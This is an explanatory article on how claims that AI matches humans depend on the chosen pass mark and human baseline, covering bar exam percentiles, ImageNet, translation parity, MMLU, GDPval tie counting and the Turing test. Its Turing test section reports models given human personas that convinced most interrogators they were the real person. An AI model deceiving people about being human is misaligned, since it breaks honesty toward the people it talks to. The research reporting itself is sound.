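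*GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) also reports percentiles against a documented reference group, American plastic-surgery trainees who take the exam during their training. GPT-4 answered 78% of the 2021 questions correctly, up from 51% for GPT-3.5. The official table for 1,255 trainees places those scores in the 97th and 3rd percentiles. The paper also breaks the comparison down by year of training. Unlike OpenAI's readers, its readers can see who the models were compared with. The jump of 94 percentile points still sounds bigger than it was, because most trainees scored within the 27 percentage points between the two models.

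### How newer models do

Models have improved a good deal on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam since 2023. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026), a press release from a legal software company, reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered between 88.5% and 93.5% of 200 bar questions correctly. Descrybe was promoting its own product and had no reason to overstate its rivals' scores, which makes the figures more credible as a lower bound. Labs have released stronger models since. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranks models on a broad set of legal reasoning tasks and has no pass mark. Its top three models scored about 88.5% in October 2026, within 0.26 points of each other.

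Written exams have given more mixed results. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested models on Indian legal exams. On the multiple-choice papers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the historical top human scores by an average of 14 points on one exam and 25 on another. On written papers from the exam that qualifies lawyers to file cases in India's Supreme Court, five graders each marked answers by Gemini and by a human. All five gave the human a higher total, but the gap ranged from 9 points to 50. On the paper about advocacy and ethics, three of the five preferred Gemini. Nobody would have noticed how much the result depended on who was marking if there had been a single grader, or two working together as on GPT-4's essays.

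Results on the Thai bar exam were similar. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), researchers mixed essays by eight models with essays by 42 students and had them graded blind. The usual pass mark was 15 out of 30. The models averaged 13.1 points and the students 12.0. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 20, one point below the best student, while at least five of the eight models failed. One could truthfully report that AI outscored law students, that most AI models failed the bar, or that the best models passed easily. Which claim a writer makes depends on whether "AI" means the average model or the best one, and whether the comparison is with the students or the pass mark. Three of the models got zero or one point on the question that depended on a distinction between two kinds of legal rule.

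Comparisons like GPT-4's will become harder to check in the United States. States are replacing the old exam with the NextGen version between July 2026 and July 2028, and according to NCBE's magazine, candidates will get one composite score, with no separate results for sections or question types. Martínez was able to find that GPT-4 was much weaker on the written half only because the old exam scored its two halves separately.

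### Whether a pass predicts professional work

The day after GPT-4's release, Katz's university, Illinois Tech, issued a press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), stating that the result proved that AI could "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". The exam cannot support that claim. Martínez notes that it tests general principles, not the law of any particular state, and that lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions for a living. He adds that a model with so much text stored in its parameters effectively takes a closed-book exam with the book open. In *AI and the Bar Exam*, published in the bar examiners' magazine, Oranje was "surprised and disappointed" that GPT-4 had not scored 100%.

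In 2023, the model that did better on the multiple-choice questions also wrote better essays. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, while ChatGPT averaged 3.0 on the essays and 2.8 on the performance tests. Katz and colleagues examined the answers and found that GPT-4 cited the relevant rules more reliably and reached the right conclusion more often. A large gap in exam scores therefore probably does indicate a gap in legal skill between two models, but it doesn't show how either compares with a working lawyer. GPT-4 was at the 79th percentile of first-time candidates on multiple choice and the 42nd on the written half, so one part of the exam was a poor guide even to the other. Leading models now pass the American exam comfortably, so a pass no longer distinguishes between them.

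Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, describes an experiment in which 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or an AI tutor had written them. In nearly 3,000 comparisons, the graders preferred the AI answer 75% of the time. Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* adds that they also flagged the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often, which suggests they weren't just rewarding fluent prose. This is much better evidence of professional-level ability than the bar exam gave in 2023, because the professors were doing part of their own job, they judged the answers blind, and no one had to choose a pass mark. However, the experiment covered only one subject, and the questions were already written. A practising lawyer must also find out the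 facts from a client, who may leave out important ones.

A medical study suggests that models that would do well on an exam can still fall short at this last step. Andrew Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models given the full descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Some users left out symptoms, and some ignored a correct suggestion. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, but an exam would not show this because its questions supply all the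 relevant facts.

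## Human parity and the choice of humans

Most AI benchmarks have no pass mark, so developers often use human results as the threshold. A claim of human parity means that a system's result equals or exceeds a stated human baseline. That baseline often comes from a few people working under particular conditions, and sometimes from one person, although the claim sounds like a comparison with humanity in general.

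### The 5% error rate on ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs where no guess matched the label. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won. To compare this with human ability, the organisers tested two people and published the results in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

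Each of the two annotators saw a photograph beside a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and picked five categories. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test. His error rate was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. The other annotator practised on only 100 and labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. Almost half of this annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category in the list.

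Researchers took Karpathy's 5.1% as the human error rate. In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error of 4.94%, 0.16 percentage points lower, and claimed in their paper's subtitle to have surpassed human-level performance. The standard error of Karpathy's result is √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.57 points, more than three times the gap. This standard error reflects only the random choice of photographs, and the other annotator's result suggests that testing a different person could have changed the human error rate much more. The Microsoft team added that their result didn't make machine vision better than human vision in general.

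Other human baselines would have moved the date of the milestone by years. The best entry of 2013, with an error of 11.7%, had already beaten the less practised annotator. The organisers also estimated the error of an "optimistic" human by counting a photograph as correct if either person was right, which gave 2.4% on the 204 photographs that both had labelled. No winner got below that until 2017, when the winning error was about 2.25%. But this baseline is too demanding, because two people with five guesses each have up to ten between them, and the programs had five.

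Both people and programs also had to match ImageNet's own labels, many of which were wrong. In 2014 the organisers found about five bad labels among Karpathy's 1,500 photographs, but they inspected only the photographs that he or GoogLeNet had missed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues checked the contest's whole validation set, a separate set used to check programs during development. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect and found that a third of the photographs fitted more than one category. With the corrected labels, top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, rose by up to 1.2% for programs trained on ImageNet and by 5–6% for general-purpose models that take images as well as text. People's accuracy would presumably rise too, but nobody knows by how much, so the 5.1% can't simply carry over to the corrected test.

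### Microsoft's translation claim

In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had reached human parity. Bilingual crowd workers rated translations of single sentences on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. The result depended on which humans the system was compared with. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of professional translators, but they were significantly higher than those of translations that non-professionals had produced through crowdsourcing.

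Microsoft released its data, and within months two groups had repeated the comparison under other conditions. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, replaced the crowd workers with professional translators, who chose between the machine's version and a human's for whole articles as well as single sentences. When asked which version of a single sentence better conveyed the original's meaning, the translators preferred the machine in 50% of cases and the human in 41%, which was not a significant difference. For whole articles, they preferred the human in 52% of cases and the machine in 37%, a significant difference. On fluency, they preferred the human translations in both settings. Someone who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that the spelling of a name has changed since the previous paragraph, or that a pronoun now refers to the wrong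 person.

Toral and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, noted that about half of the Chinese sentences were English news translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so it is easier to translate back. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine's. Professional translators also told the two apart more reliably than non-experts did, and agreed with each other more often.

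Microsoft's choices followed the normal practice of translation contests at the time, which rated isolated sentences and mixed both kinds of source text. The choices were defensible, but they all made machine and human translations harder to tell apart. News readers mostly read whole articles originally written in the source language, so the two later studies came closer to the question raised by headlines about "human parity". Those studies concern a 2018 system and don't show how well current models translate.

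### Why "no significant difference" is a weak criterion

A difference is statistically significant if it would rarely arise by chance between two equally good options, where "rarely" usually means less than 5% of the time. A study can fail to find a significant difference because the options are equally good, or because it was too small to detect that one is better. Microsoft's study collected well over a thousand ratings per system, so size wasn't its main problem. But defining parity as the lack of a significant difference would let anyone with a small enough study claim parity.

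Suppose judges compare pairs of translations and prefer the human one 55% of the time in the long run. If the two were equally good, the share preferring the human one would be 50%, with a standard error of √(0.25 / *n*) over *n* comparisons. The result is significant if the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

| | 100 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
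| Share preferring the human that would refute parity | above 59.8% | above 53.1% |
| Verdict if 55% prefer the human | parity | no parity |
| Chance of a "parity" verdict if the true share is 55% | 83% | 11% |

Translation quality is the same in both columns, but a developer who runs the smaller study will announce parity about five times out of six, and one who runs the larger study about one time in nine. With ten comparisons, the judges could prefer the human translation eight times and the result would still count as parity. Claims that judges in a Turing test couldn't tell a machine from a person have the same weakness when there are few judges.

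The criterion becomes too strict in very large studies. Over 100,000 comparisons, a 50.4% preference for the human would be statistically significant, so the machine would fall short of parity because of a difference that no reader would notice.

Medical researchers who want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an established one use a better method, the non-inferiority trial. They decide in advance how much worse the new drug could be without the difference mattering, and the trial succeeds only if the data rule out anything worse. If the tolerable gap for translations were five points, a study with evenly split judges would need about 385 comparisons to reduce the usual 95% margin of error (1.96 standard errors) to five points. With only 100 comparisons, the margin would be almost ten points, and the study could show parity only if the judges preferred the machine at least 55 times.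 Somebody still has to choose the tolerable gap by judgement, but the burden of proof is then on the person making the claim, and a small study makes parity harder to show.

### Gemini Ultra and the MMLU baseline

In December 2023, Google claimed that Gemini had outperformed human experts on the 57-subject MMLU benchmark, based on a score of 90.0% against a human baseline of 89.8%. The score came from an unusual method in which Gemini Ultra answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough answers agreed, the majority answer counted. Otherwise, the model's most likely answer without written reasoning counted. Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

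The usual method at the time was to show a model five solved examples and take its first answer. Google's technical report gave results for both methods and for GPT-4:

| | Usual method | 32 reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |

With the usual method, Gemini Ultra scored six points below the experts and also trailed GPT-4. With 32 answers to each question, it scored above both. Google's launch announcement compared Gemini's score from the 32-answer method with GPT-4's score from the usual one. Neither method is the correct one. The 32-answer method is a fair way to measure a model's best performance, but people who sit an exam don't get 32 attempts at each question.

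MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a 90% score is about 0.25 points. The gap between that score and the experts' was about 30 questions, or just under one standard error. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which would be about 900 questions.

The human figure is even less certain. The benchmark's makers estimated it, and Google's report cited it without a sample size or margin of error. If the estimate were based on 1,000 answers, its standard error would be about one point, several times the gap between the model's score and the human figure. "Human expert" here means a specialist in each subject answering that subject's questions. No individual could score 89.8% on the whole test, since that would take expertise in law, medicine and physics at once. Later models passed 89.8% without repeated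 sampling, so the claim would now hold for the leading systems, but in 2023 it depended on how the model was prompted.

### How evaluators collect human baselines

These three cases are typical. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 studies that included human baselines and concluded that their methods were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support claims of superhuman performance. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, including Wei, 2026) lists the main problems the review found: many samples were small or consisted of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models sometimes answered different questions, and reports left out the uncertainty of the human result. Wei, Paskov and colleagues turned their recommendations into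 a reporting checklist.

Comparisons between people and a model can mislead when the two answer different questions. If people answer a sample of 200 questions and the model answers all 2,000, an unusually easy or hard sample will shift the human baseline. A reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell whether the sample was easy or hard.

Reports describe the conditions people worked under even less often than they state how many people took part. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that test models on images and text. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one stated the participants' time limit and only one gave their screen resolution. A person with ten seconds and a small picture will probably do worse than one with five minutes and a zoom button, so the 47 baselines with neither detail are hard to repeat or interpret. An AI model collected the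 relevant passages for the audit, and a researcher checked each entry against the original report.

### Two proposals for a better reference group

Two proposals from 2026 try to settle in advance which people AI systems should be compared with, though they choose different populations. Under either proposal, each benchmark wouldn't need its own small panel.

Romero and colleagues want to measure every system against the whole of humanity. They give each question a difficulty level

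*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. A model that can handle reasoning questions up to level 2 can then do what about 1% of people can do, whichever benchmark the questions came from.

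Nobody has given a test to a representative sample of the world, so Romero and colleagues estimate *p*. They start from published results, including an international school test taken by 15-year-olds and a reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They then describe the test-takers to a language model and ask it how the world's population would have done. To check the method, they give the model one subgroup's results, such as those of younger participants, and ask it to predict the known results of the full sample.

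On one set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroups' own results. On questions from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results, so the language model's adjustment lowered the correlation. Romero and colleagues also found that errors grew with cultural distance, which is a serious problem for a method meant to extrapolate from a few well-studied groups to everyone else.

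Their results also show that an uncalibrated scale can mislead. They had assumed a base of 10 for every ability, but the data suggested a base of about 32 for handling large volumes of material and about 5 for knowledge. Level 2 would therefore mean one person in 1,000 for volume and one in 26 for knowledge. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so questions rated as harder were not noticeably harder for people.

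In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) chose a narrower group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary (high school) education. They reason that real work draws on knowledge that people acquire by adulthood, usually through schooling. These adults would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and access to tools. Evaluators would report the percentage of them that the system outperformed in each of ten areas, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. The tasks would be secret, and an outside party would check the results.

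The education requirement substantially changes a system's percentile. Suppose a system outperforms 60% of adults who finished secondary school. If half of all adults did not finish, and the system outperforms all of them, it outperforms 80% of adults overall. The requirement is easier to accept because Burnell and colleagues distinguish levels of performance rather than giving a single verdict. They describe a system above the median in all ten areas as likely to do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile as able to match almost anyone in the sample. They considered requiring a system to equal the best person tested but preferred the 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to calculate.

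The right human comparison group depends on the question. The median adult can't draft a contract or read a scan, so a model could far outperform them on legal or medical tasks and still be no use to a law firm or hospital. A firm that wants to know whether a model can do a job needs to compare it with people who do that job.

### Counting ties in GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models' work with that of human professionals. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a sales presentation or a care schedule. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the main results come from a subset of 220. For each task, another expert from the same occupation sees the request and ranks the human's work and the model's work without being told which is which. Three graders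 judged each of a model's three attempts on each task, which made 1,980 comparisons per model.

The human baseline is one piece of work by one experienced person for each task, and equal performance should score 50%. Graders rated the work of the best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or equal to the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) announced this result, although graders had preferred the human's work in more than half of the comparisons.

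In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) described GPT-5.2 Thinking as the company's first model to perform "at or above a human expert level", because it won or tied 70.9% of comparisons. An appendix on the same page gives two other ways of counting, one that includes only clear wins and one in which there are no ties:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
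| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| No ties | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking won 49.8% of comparisons, tied 21.1% and lost 29.1%. The human professionals therefore won or tied 50.2%, so by the same rule they too performed at or above the level of GPT-5.2. When ties count in favour of the model, a 50% score does not indicate equality, because two equally good competitors who tie 21.1% of the time would each win or tie (100 + 21.1) / 2, or about 60.6%, of their comparisons.

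OpenAI's claim still holds after this correction. When ties are excluded, which treats both sides alike, the model won 61% of comparisons, 11 points above equality. Even if comparisons on the same task were so similar that only the 220 tasks counted as independent, the standard error would be about 3.4 points. The margin over the professionals was about half the one implied by the 70.9% figure. The public leaderboard reports both statistics, and Epoch AI shows the win rate by default.

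Whether ties count matters less for newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, from April 2026, reports wins or ties in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons for that model and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's clear wins would fall below half only if ties made up more than a third of its comparisons. Counting ties could still decide whether Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 67.3%, passes the halfway mark, because with a tie rate like GPT-5.2's it would clearly win only about 46% of comparisons. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra contained no GDPval result but highlighted ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments where one baseline is the median person tested.

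The tasks given to the professionals matter as much as how OpenAI counted the results. They came with full instructions and all the necessary files, and left out work that depends on talking to people or on unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, so that the model had to work out what was needed, GPT-5 did worse. The results also varied by type of document. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text and 46% on PDFs. Graders sometimes could have guessed which work was the model's, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so win rates depend partly on who graded.

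### What a rough comparison can still tell us

Despite their criticisms, Romero and colleagues want to keep human comparisons. People have a good sense of what other people can do, so a human reference helps them judge when AI could automate a task or create a risk. An error of 6.7% on ImageNet means little to someone who has never seen the photographs. The two annotators' results, though flawed, showed that the 2010 winning program was far worse than either annotator and that the 2014 winner was somewhere in the human range.

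A rough human baseline is also enough when the gap is large. Romero and colleagues reported that experts scored about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 92.4%, according to OpenAI. Another panel with similar qualifications might well have scored 65% or 75%, but the model would still have been clearly ahead.

Comparing the kinds of mistakes that people and a model make can be more informative than comparing their total error rates. The ImageNet organisers estimated that 21% of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, while Karpathy made no errors of that kind. Confusing similar animals, such as the more than 120 breeds of dog, accounted for 37% of his errors and 7% of GoogLeNet's. These figures would have been more useful to someone deciding where to use GoogLeNet in 2014 than the 1.7-point gap between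 the total error rates.

GDPval's comparison with professionals also gives an estimate of the win rate at which a model starts to save time, which is well below parity. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The average task takes the expert 404 minutes and a review takes 109. If *w* is the share of tasks on which the model's work is good enough, and the model's own running time is negligible, the expected time is 109 + (1 − *w*) × 404 minutes. The model therefore saves time when *w* is above 109 / 404, or about 27%. By this estimate, GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, reduced the expert's expected time by about 12%.

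The calculation counts only the time needed to redo the work after a failure. When other experts examined GPT-5's losing entries, they most often judged the work usable but weaker than the human's. They rated roughly 3% of the losses as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly one in 55 of its pieces of work was a catastrophic failure. A careful reviewer might catch most of these, and then a model below parity can still be worth using. Without a reviewer, even a model that beats the professionals on most tasks could do more harm than they would.

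## The Turing test and the 30 per cent line

In the Turing test, a machine's score is how often people take it for a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss. Since then people have judged machines by at least three different thresholds. The most famous, that a machine passes if it fools 30% of its judges, comes from a forecast Turing made.

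### What Turing wrote

Turing began with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The interrogator has to say which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" if a machine took the man's part. This comparison is the nearest thing to a pass mark in the paper. A machine does well if it misleads interrogators about as often as a man does when he pretends to be a woman. Turing gave no percentage or time limit for the comparison.

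The percentage comes several pages later, where Turing sets out his own beliefs before answering objections. He expected that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questions. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would talk of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Both statements were guesses about the year 2000, but later readers treated the corresponding 30% chance of error as a pass threshold.

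Turing's later remarks also suggest that he didn't mean 30% as a pass mark. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 1952 radio discussion he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed. If 30% were the pass mark, he would have moved his forecast of a pass from about 2000 to 2052 or later in only two years. He may have become more pessimistic, but it is more likely that he thought fooling 30% of people for five minutes fell well short of passing. In the 1952 discussion he also described a version in which the machine must fool a "considerable portion" of a jury, but he didn't give a number.

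### How the forecast became a pass mark

By 2012 journalists were treating Turing's forecast as a threshold. At a contest that June, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 29% of its judges. One judge wrote in Gizmodo's *What It's Like to Judge the Turing Test* that the chatbot had "nearly passed", falling just short of "the 30 per cent mark suggested by Turing".

Two years later, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that Goostman had become the first program to pass the test, by convincing 33% of the judges at an event at the Royal Society in London that it was human. The announcement defined passing as fooling judges more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations, and said Turing had set this milestone. Each of the 30 judges questioned Goostman and a hidden person at the same time, and did the same with four other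 chatbots.

The organisers' own account, Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, shows how much the 33% depended on the way they counted. Judges could mark each of the two as human, machine or unsure. Ten of the 30 did not mark Goostman as a machine, but four of those ten had marked it "unsure", so only six had actually said it was human. Other ways of counting the same 30 verdicts give very different results:

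| What counts as fooling a judge | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Judge mistook each for the other | 2 | 7% |
| Judge called Goostman human | 6 | 20% |
| Judge did not call Goostman a machine | 10 | 33% |
| Judge did not correctly identify both | 13 | 43% |

Warwick and Shah considered the last two and chose 33% as the stricter. The first is closest to Turing's game, where the interrogator has to say which is the human and which is the machine, and can be wrong only by swapping them. But it is too harsh on Goostman, because seven judges gave both the same verdict and would have had to choose between them. If those seven had split evenly and the others had followed their stated leanings, six or seven judges in 30, or about 22%, would have been wrong.

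Even by the organisers' count, Goostman passed by one judge, because nine out of 30 is exactly 30% and the rule required more. The standard error of a 33% result from 30 judges is about 8.6 percentage points, so the event could not show whether Goostman's long-run rate was above or below the line.

Critics mostly attacked the chatbot's behaviour. Goostman claimed to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to forgive its bad English and its ignorance. Vladimir Veselov, one of its developers, said the age had been chosen partly for that reason. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported the complaint that the persona masked its odd answers. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* publicised the objections of Murray Shanahan, a computing professor there. Goostman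 was also not the first program to pass by the 30% rule. A program had fooled five of ten judges in 1991, and a version of the chatbot Cleverbot won 59% of the votes at a festival in 2011, although Cleverbot got only 7% at the Royal Society. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ended in 2019, required a program to fool half the judges to win its silver medal, and never awarded it.

### Tests with one witness

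Large language models made the test harder to dismiss, and researchers began to run it as a controlled experiment. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, started with a public online game. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they reported that interrogators judged GPT-4 with its best-performing prompt to be human in 49.7% of games, and judged real people to be human in 66%.

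*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an experiment with 500 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator talked for five minutes to one witness, either a person or a program, and then said which it was. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, and real people 67%. They judged ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, human 22% of the time.

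Jones and Bergen called the 30% benchmark arbitrary and used 50% instead, because at that rate interrogators are no better than chance at spotting the machine. GPT-4's result did not differ significantly from 50%, but that is a weak criterion when the sample is small. They included ELIZA to check that the experiment could detect a bad imitation.

A result of 50% is also hard to interpret when there is only one witness, because the rate depends on how trusting the interrogators are as well as on the machine. The rate for real people is a better reference because the interrogators' trust affects it too. GPT-4 was 13 points below that rate, a statistically significant difference, so the interrogators could distinguish it from people to some extent, despite the paper's title.

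### Tests with two witnesses

In the three-party version, the interrogator questions a person and a machine at once and must pick the human. Every time the machine wins, the person loses. A machine that matches people therefore wins half its games, which makes the 50% line the same as the human rate.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 such games with 126 of their university's undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Interrogators had up to five minutes and saw both conversations on a split screen. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

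With the persona, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. Without it, the rates were 36% and 38%. Interrogators picked ELIZA in 23% of games and GPT-4o, without a persona, in 21%.

The results also depended on who asked the questions. LLaMa with the persona won 65% of its games against people from Prolific and 45% against undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with each other and could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. Even so, the students picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 69% of the time.

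Five minutes is short for two conversations, so the researchers repeated the test for a fixed 15 minutes, with 205 new people from Prolific. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. In the five-minute test, LLaMa had won 65% against the same kind of interrogator, so the extra time may have helped people a little, but they still could not reliably identify the human.

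### The test that GPT-4-Turbo failed

Temtsin and colleagues, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, objected that nobody had followed Turing's instructions, and ran both of his games without a time limit. In 37 laboratory games, interrogators talked to OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and a person on separate laptops, and 36 correctly identified the machine. In another 37 games, a man pretended to be a woman, and only 16 interrogators correctly identified him. The man therefore succeeded 57% of the time and the machine 3%, so the machine failed badly by Turing's own comparison.

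Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature and suggest that short time limits may explain them. Their interrogators took longer than five minutes, typically about 12 with the computer and 24 with the man and woman. But the researchers found no significant effect of a game's length on whether the interrogator was right, and persona-prompted models also passed the 15-minute test in San Diego.

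The model and its prompt are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and it was prompted to give formal answers of up to two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors. GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4-Turbo, won only 21% of its games in San Diego without a persona. No experiment has varied the model, prompt, time limit and setting one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The New Zealand result is good evidence that one model with one prompt could not fool people who had unlimited time. It is weak evidence about newer models, although Temtsin and colleagues think it might generalise to them.

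### The same results under three lines

The table below applies each threshold to the raw rates. The human rate is usually the share of real people whom judges took for human in the same test. For Goostman, it is instead the share of hidden people whom judges did not mark as machines, to match how the organisers counted. For GPT-4-Turbo, it is the success rate of the men who pretended to be women.

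| Protocol | System | Rate | Human rate | Over 30% | At least 50% | At least the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two witnesses, 5 min, "unsure" allowed (2014) | Goostman | 33% | 83% | pass | fail | fail |
| One witness, 5 min (2024) | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | pass | pass | fail |
| | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | pass | pass | fail |
| | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | fail | fail | fail |
| Two witnesses, 5 min (2026) | GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 27% | pass | pass | pass |
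| | LLaMa, persona | 56% | 44% | pass | pass | pass |
| | LLaMa, no persona | 38% | 62% | pass | fail | fail |
| | GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | 64% | pass | fail | fail |
| | ELIZA | 23% | 77% | fail | fail | fail |
| Two witnesses, 15 min (2026) | GPT-5, persona | 59% | 41% | pass | pass | pass |
| | LLaMa, persona | 56% | 44% | pass | pass | pass |
| | ELIZA | 17% | 83% | fail | fail | fail |
| Two witnesses, no time limit (2025) | GPT-4-Turbo | 3% | 57% | fail | fail | fail |

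Five of the 13 verdicts depend on which line is used. Goostman and the two models without a persona pass only at 30%, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 pass at 50% but fall short of real people. The models with a persona pass under every line, and GPT-4-Turbo passes under none.

The 30% line is so low that it hardly separates modern systems from ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. ELIZA won 20 of its 73 five-minute games (27%) against participants recruited through Prolific. With two more wins, it would have crossed the line that supposedly marked a milestone in 2014.

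The 50% line is also hard to interpret when a machine scores well above it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that by the test's own logic a machine should never outperform people, so its best possible score is 50%. An interrogator who reversed every verdict about GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time, so the machine differed from people in some way that interrogators noticed. Jones and Bergen reply that two real people would also differ in how human they seem, and that a successful machine only has to seem more human than most people. Their reply is reasonable if the question is whether a machine can deceive people, since interrogators who pick the machine as the human over a real person have been deceived. It is weaker if passing means that machines and people are indistinguishable.

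### What passing shows

Jones and Bergen say GPT-4.5, LLaMa and GPT-5 pass, but they interpret the test as a measure of humanlikeness more than of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their verdicts by mentioning style, such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen think the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which can change as people get used to chatbots.

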